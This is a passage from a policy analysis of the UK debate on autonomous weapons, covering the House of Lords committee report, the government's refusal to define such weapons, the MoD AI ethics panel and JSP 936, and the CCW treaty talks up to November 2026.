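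This goes well beyond the existing British commitment to human political control, which allows AI elsewhere in the system as long as people make the decision. But it is unclear how much the committee wanted to prohibit. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told the Lords that AI could improve early warning and help analysts compare intelligence. He also told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI might inform decisions at times of tension, and that the committee was concerned about handing the decisions themselves to AI. A complete prohibition could rule out some of the uses he seemed to accept.

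The committee also warned that armed groups could combine commercial drones with freely available AI software, and that the UK was doing too little to protect its own systems from interference. It used the term "sole-ownership fallacy" for planning as if only one's own side would have autonomous weapons.

### Three ways to classify Phalanx

Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends warships against missiles, may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on the definition. Hamilton told the Lords that most of the Royal Navy's major ships carry it. Sailors can operate it manually or let it identify incoming targets and open fire by itself.

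In automatic mode, Phalanx fits Article 36's broad description because its sensors determine exactly where and when it fires. But Moyes did not want to ban such defences, because he thought people controlled them effectively. He would require the users of any autonomous weapon to understand what triggers it and to limit where and how long it operates.

The committee defined a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further human intervention. Phalanx seems to meet this definition too. The only doubt is over the word "lethal", because a missile has nobody aboard, but the gun could also kill the crew of an aircraft. Article 36 (2023) objected to the word for a similar reason, arguing that death is a possible outcome of using a weapon and not a characteristic of the weapon.

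The committee's "partially" autonomous category covers systems with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in functions such as identification and engagement. Phalanx fits both this description and the definition of fully autonomous, so the two categories overlap. If Phalanx counts as fully autonomous, the Royal Navy already has such weapons, and Minto was wrong to tell the Lords that Britain had none.

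The ministry avoids this difficulty by having no definition and judging each weapon case by case. But Britain had already supported a joint paper that the United States submitted to the CCW. Article 36 pointed out that this paper described autonomous weapons in general in almost the same words as the committee's test for "fully" autonomous weapons.

The Navy could keep Phalanx under all three approaches. Article 36's approach would place legal duties on the people who use it. The committee's labels would not have banned any weapons, but they would have made it harder for ministers to say that Britain has no autonomous weapons. The ministry's approach leaves the judgement to officials.

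### What members thought of the witnesses

Hamilton complained in the 2024 debate that the committee had heard from too many people from Stop Killer Robots, and that when members raised Phalanx, the campaigners "said that this did not apply to that". At least five of the 35 witnesses had ties to the campaign: Moyes, Yusef, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the software engineer Laura Nolan, and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International.

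The campaigners also disagreed about whether Phalanx is an autonomous weapon. Moyes counted missile defences as autonomous weapons, but at the same hearing Sharkey excluded Phalanx, placing it among weapons that "sense and react to military objects". Sharkey's distinction depends on the target. For example, the German gun MANTIS shoots down mortar shells but could also locate the mortar that fired them. He would call it an autonomous weapon if it automatically attacked that position without checking for civilians.

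Hamilton and the campaign agreed on the policy. On 29 June 2023 he asked whether the campaign wanted Britain to scrap all its autonomous weapons, and Nolan replied that it was not asking anybody to get rid of missile defences. Hamilton said he had thought the campaign's name "meant what it said on the tin", and that he was happy with her answer. But ten months later he again warned the Lords against stopping "all lethal robots".

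Lord Houghton, the former Chief of the Defence Staff, was harsher. He called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and said others seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one. He said the technical experts disagreed so widely about risks and timescales that members kept fearing they had missed a decisive fact. Houghton stressed that these were his personal views. He still thought the need to keep humans in charge was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

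Drone Wars UK also criticised the committee, writing that some members had seemed to struggle with the technical concepts behind autonomous weapons.

### The ethics panel

The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel first met in March 2021. It was supposed to meet every quarter, but had met only six times by September 2023. For most of that period the ministry kept the panel's minutes and terms of reference private. According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023), when panel member and Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo gave evidence, Lord Browne asked her about the secrecy and whether she was comfortable on a panel whose advice nobody outside could see. She said these were good questions for the ministry.

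Drone Wars UK obtained panel papers under freedom of information law and published them that August in *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023). They showed that the ministry's guidance on applying its ethical principles was still in draft, with "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". Independent members had repeatedly asked for the panel to work openly. Drone Wars UK blamed the ministry for the slow progress and said the members seemed keen to do more.

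The ministry began to change its position before the Lords reported. On 15 September 2023 its second most senior official told the panel that the ministry wanted to publish the panel's minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). In December the committee wrote that it had not yet found the transparency and challenge that the government claimed were central to its approach. It called on the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to examine autonomous weapons and the use of the ethical principles in war. The ministry replied that the panel's remit already covered both.

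By the debate in April 2024, the Ministry of Defence had published the AI ethics advisory panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes from its first six meetings. Officials had blanked out some passages, including parts of a discussion about whether ethical principles would restrict the armed forces' freedom of action (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2021). Later in 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, which sets detailed rules for applying the principles, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

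The ministry's change of mind is the most plausible case of Drone Wars UK influencing events, since the ministry announced it a few weeks after the group published the papers. But panel members and Browne had been pressing for the same thing, and Burt's submission did not mention the panel. The committee's report probably helped hold the ministry to its promise. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that, at a meeting in January 2024, panel members called the Lords' attention to transparency "helpful" and urged the ministry to publish as much as it could.

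The panel became more open but met less often. In February 2025 its chair said that the Ministry of Defence would continue to publish the minutes routinely. The panel did not meet again until 3 December, when members asked for more frequent meetings. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence, in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, announced an AI Expert Advisory Group "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. The taskforce in the title is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls so that it can develop military AI quickly. Drone Wars UK, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), took this to mean that the new group had replaced the panel, with experts "apparently being preferred to ethics". Drone Wars UK also says, in *Challenging increased secrecy around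 Britain's military programmes*, that the ministry now refuses to release information about its programmes that it used to share regularly.

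## Why the government refused a definition and a new treaty

The Conservative government replied to the Lords in February 2024. It accepted many of the committee's 36 points, but it refused to define autonomous weapons, to support a quick international agreement on them, or to seek a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. Ministers believed that the law already banned what people feared, and that adding to it would restrain Britain more than its enemies.

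### Whether existing law is enough

The Ministry of Defence argued that international humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. On this view, a treaty that repeated the existing rules would add nothing, and one that went further would ban weapons that Britain could otherwise use lawfully.

In the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024), Lord Lisvane argued that a government hoping to lead the world on responsible AI should press for an early agreement. He cited reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza as evidence of the urgency. But those reports do not show a gap in the law, since IHL already forbids attacks that target civilians or harm them excessively.

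The committee argued more persuasively that states do not agree on what a weapon must do to comply with IHL. The Ministry of Defence partly conceded this when it told the Lords that Britain had proposed an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if the application were already clear. Burt's worry that states stretch IHL to suit themselves is another reason for a clearer text.

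According to UNA-UK, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told a Westminster roundtable in 2025 that machines lack the judgement that distinction and proportionality require, so weapons without meaningful human control cannot meet existing legal standards. The government already promises such control, but only as a policy, which a later government could drop and which does not bind any other country.

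### The fear that a definition would lead to a ban

The Ministry of Defence had told the committee that a narrow definition might soon go out of date. In its formal response, it gave the more political reason that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", with Russia at war in Ukraine, though it did not accuse the committee of wanting a ban.

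The ministry was right about the campaigners' aims, since Burt wanted treaty talks to produce an international definition and then prohibit some of the weapons it covered. But defining a weapon does not oblige a government to ban it. The United States, for example, has an official definition and still opposes a binding treaty.

Several peers thought the refusal harmed Britain. In Hansard, Lord Browne compared regulating weapons without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. He also recalled Mariarosaria Taddeo's warning that vague terms let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them autonomous. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, said the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to talk to allies and industry. She suggested an agreed framework instead, but the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, did not take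 this up. He said a definition would do nothing to strengthen the lawful use of these weapons.

### Control over a weapon's whole life

The committee's definitions depend on what a weapon can do once somebody activates it. The Ministry of Defence objected that this ignores the controls people apply at other times. Before a weapon is used, officials test it, train its operators and write the rules for it. During an operation, commanders set its limits and monitor it, and afterwards they investigate what happened and update the system. The ministry feared that a ban based on a definition could cover a weapon because it had the potential to act autonomously, even if people had prevented it from doing so.

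This is a good objection to banning weapons based on their capabilities. The same gun poses different dangers at sea and in a city, and the ministry said it might allow more autonomy at sea. The objection is weaker against rules on how people use a weapon, such as the limits on area and duration that Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed.

It is less clear whether earlier controls can make up for a lack of control during the attack itself. The case of the RAF Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 supports both sides. Patriot's designers and the people who trained the battery's crew shaped the outcome long before it fired, which is consistent with the ministry's argument, but their mistakes left the crew about a minute to notice that anything was wrong.

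### What adversaries would do

The Ministry of Defence also predicted that hostile states would use treaties and international pressure to hold back legitimate research while building unsafe weapons themselves. Minto told the Lords that agreeing quickly on an instrument would therefore be "a gift to our adversaries".

That remark applies better to a binding treaty than to what the committee had asked for. The committee had left room for non-binding measures, which could not legally oblige Britain to give up anything, and Britain can block any text it dislikes in the CCW. The ministry could answer that even a non-binding agreement creates political pressure, which affects democracies more than Russia. But that is a reason to draft an agreement carefully, and Burt had already objected that fear of what others might do could justify any new weapon.

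Britain joined the treaty banning cluster munitions although several major military powers did not, which makes it a useful precedent. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, cited it in Hansard as an example of how law can restrain only the countries that obey it, although he said he agreed with the ban "absolutely". Andy Bailey of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign took the opposite view at the 2025 roundtable, citing the cluster munition and landmine treaties as examples of the leadership he wanted from Britain. The landmine treaty has since become a less encouraging example. In a working paper for the CCW, the UK Government (2025) noted that more states would soon be bound only by the CCW's own landmine rules, which restrict these weapons without banning them all.

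Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, gave a more practical reason to doubt that a treaty would work. In Ukraine, each side jams the radio links to the other's drones. A drone that has lost its link cannot send pictures back or receive orders, so no one can approve its attack. Attlee said that an army fighting for survival would have to use any drones it had that could choose their own targets, or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties.

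Attlee did not welcome the prospect. Earlier in the speech he had imagined a drone finding an enemy battalion with its vehicles parked close together in the open and its soldiers sitting around campfires. A competent officer would see that the unit had given up, but the drone might attack it. Lord Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had, in a sense, argued against himself.

Attlee had said that an army would have to use such drones "absent any relevant treaty", so supporters of a treaty could cite his example as a reason to negotiate one. But the example is a serious problem for Burt's version, which would ban any drone that had learned from data what to attack. It is also awkward for the government, because if jamming could force Ukraine to use fully autonomous weapons, it could force Britain to do so too, whatever ministers now intend.

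### What the government accepted

Lisvane gave the response "two cheers". The Ministry of Defence agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility for using a weapon to a machine. It accepted that operators need proper training, though they need less technical knowledge than engineers. It said it would explore a specialist trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular re-certification. It also promised to appoint someone to lead on AI recruitment and skills.

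On other points, the ministry agreed in principle without explaining how it would act. When the committee asked how much a weapon could learn in service before it needed a new legal review, the ministry replied that a "material" change would make one appropriate, but did not define "material". It agreed that Parliament should hold it to account, but did not explain how. It did not commit to publishing annual figures for AI spending, arguing that its AI was as hard to cost separately as the AI in a smartphone. On nuclear weapons, it repeated its pledge to maintain human political control and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same pledge.

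Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the response "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He had pushed for a formal way of keeping the report up to date and said the government had ignored the request.

The government's most substantial promise was a set of rules called "Dependable AI in Defence", or JSP 936. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a policy document for the whole of defence. The Ministry of Defence said JSP 936 would turn the five ethical principles of 2022 into procedures, setting out who is accountable for an AI system, what teams must do and how they report it. The ministry promised the document for early 2024 but did not issue it until later that year.

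By 2025 JSP 936 was the ministry's working guidance on AI ethics. UNA-UK reports that critics thought it paid too little attention to protecting civilians and did not make clear whom the ministry had consulted. JSP 936 is a departmental policy, so the ministry writes the rules and supervises its own compliance. Burt had wanted an independent regulator to supervise it.

### The claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons

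Minto repeated in the debate that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Clement-Jones had already told the House that the lack of a definition allowed ministers to say this. He was right that it makes the claim very hard to disprove. The Navy's Phalanx guns might already count as fully autonomous under the committee's definition, but the government has not accepted that definition or offered another.

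According to Hansard, Minto said that the ministry had some 250 AI projects under way or about to start. The ministry had listed only 73 for Drone Wars UK in 2023, and Minto did not say how officials had arrived at the new number. He also said that spending on AI-specific research had tripled in three years and totalled £115 million over that period. The spending figures suggest that military AI was growing quickly, but they do not show how much went into weapons because they also cover uses such as planning and image analysis.

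Some of the systems that peers and campaigners have named come close to the decision to fire. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who wanted the Navy to adopt AI faster, praised Startle and Sycoiea, which use AI to help a warship rank incoming threats and respond to them with weapons. Drone Wars UK's 2026 dataset, *Killing by Code*, includes the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors, commanders and weapons.

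Neither example has to be an autonomous weapon, because a person can still decide whether to attack. But a statement about individual weapons may overlook important features of a network like this. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the 2025 roundtable that the software making a decision may be spread between a vehicle and distant computers, which makes it hard to say where autonomy begins. An operator who receives a target from such a network may have little time or information to question it.

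Drone Wars UK has interpreted British trials of AI-controlled drones as a "push towards 'killer robots'", which is a prediction about where the work will lead. The list of projects and the spending figures show that the ministry is investing in military AI and keeps poor records of it, but they do not show whether it plans to build weapons outside human control.

### From the Conservatives to Labour

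Ministers rejected the committee's call for an instrument while British diplomats were helping to draft one. In November 2023 Britain and the other CCW states told their expert group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Ministry of Defence cited this mandate in its response to the Lords. The two positions are compatible if Britain wanted to take part in the talks without committing itself to a result or a date.

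After Labour took office in July 2024, its early statements suggested a change. That September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned the UN General Assembly that countries were using AI for military purposes "without agreed rules". But Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that a defence minister, asked the next month whether the government supported a treaty, said only that Britain was working constructively in the CCW. In 2025 the government said much the same as Conservative ministers had. The armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, stressed compliance with IHL, and the Strategic Defence Review warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to share its ethical standards.

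In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the best place to make progress. Article 36 thought the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere else. This is a campaign group's interpretation, but events in Geneva that September give it some support. Forty-two states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared that the expert group's draft was ready for formal negotiations. Britain did not join them, although the draft contained no ban on weapons that target people.

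In its working paper of November 2025, the UK Government praised the draft as the group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. It wanted to use the draft for "further discussions and deliberations" and did not mention negotiations. It said two key issues needed more work: how to characterise autonomous weapons and how IHL applies to them. The ministry had told the Lords that Britain did not need to settle much the same questions in a definition or a new agreement.

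### Growing support for binding rules

Britain voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, three months before it turned down the Lords committee's request for an instrument. A vote for such a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty. Later resolutions also passed easily. One received 156 votes in November 2025 and urged the CCW to complete its draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Another received 163 votes on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

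Direct statements of support are better evidence. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument, up from the 87 in Burt's evidence and now a majority of the UN's members. Seventy-six states wanted to begin negotiations from the expert group's draft, and 70 of them belonged to the CCW, which has 128 members. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots put the number of opponents of a binding instrument at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

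Support at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 was lower but still large. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the week, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) puts it at around 100. The total of 130 is higher partly because it includes states outside the convention.

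### The November 2026 conference

Before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW. Most states backed a plan of this kind, but any single state could block it.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the supporters gave way on the last night. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they considered a text to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that too. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped.

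The states agreed to that version on 21 November. They have two years to develop new rules but have still not decided whether the rules will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the agreement a significant step forward in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots said that the delay put civilians at risk.

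Britain had taken an active part in the preparations, speaking at least five times at the expert group's March session, according to Automated Decision Research. Neither Reuters nor Løvold names it among the states that resisted binding rules in November. Britain could have blocked the result but accepted it, and the result resembles what it had been asking for. The talks will stay in the CCW and proceed by consensus, with the legal form left open.

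Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties negotiated them that way, so no single state could veto them. If enough states did the same for autonomous weapons, Britain could no longer block a treaty and would have to decide whether to join it.
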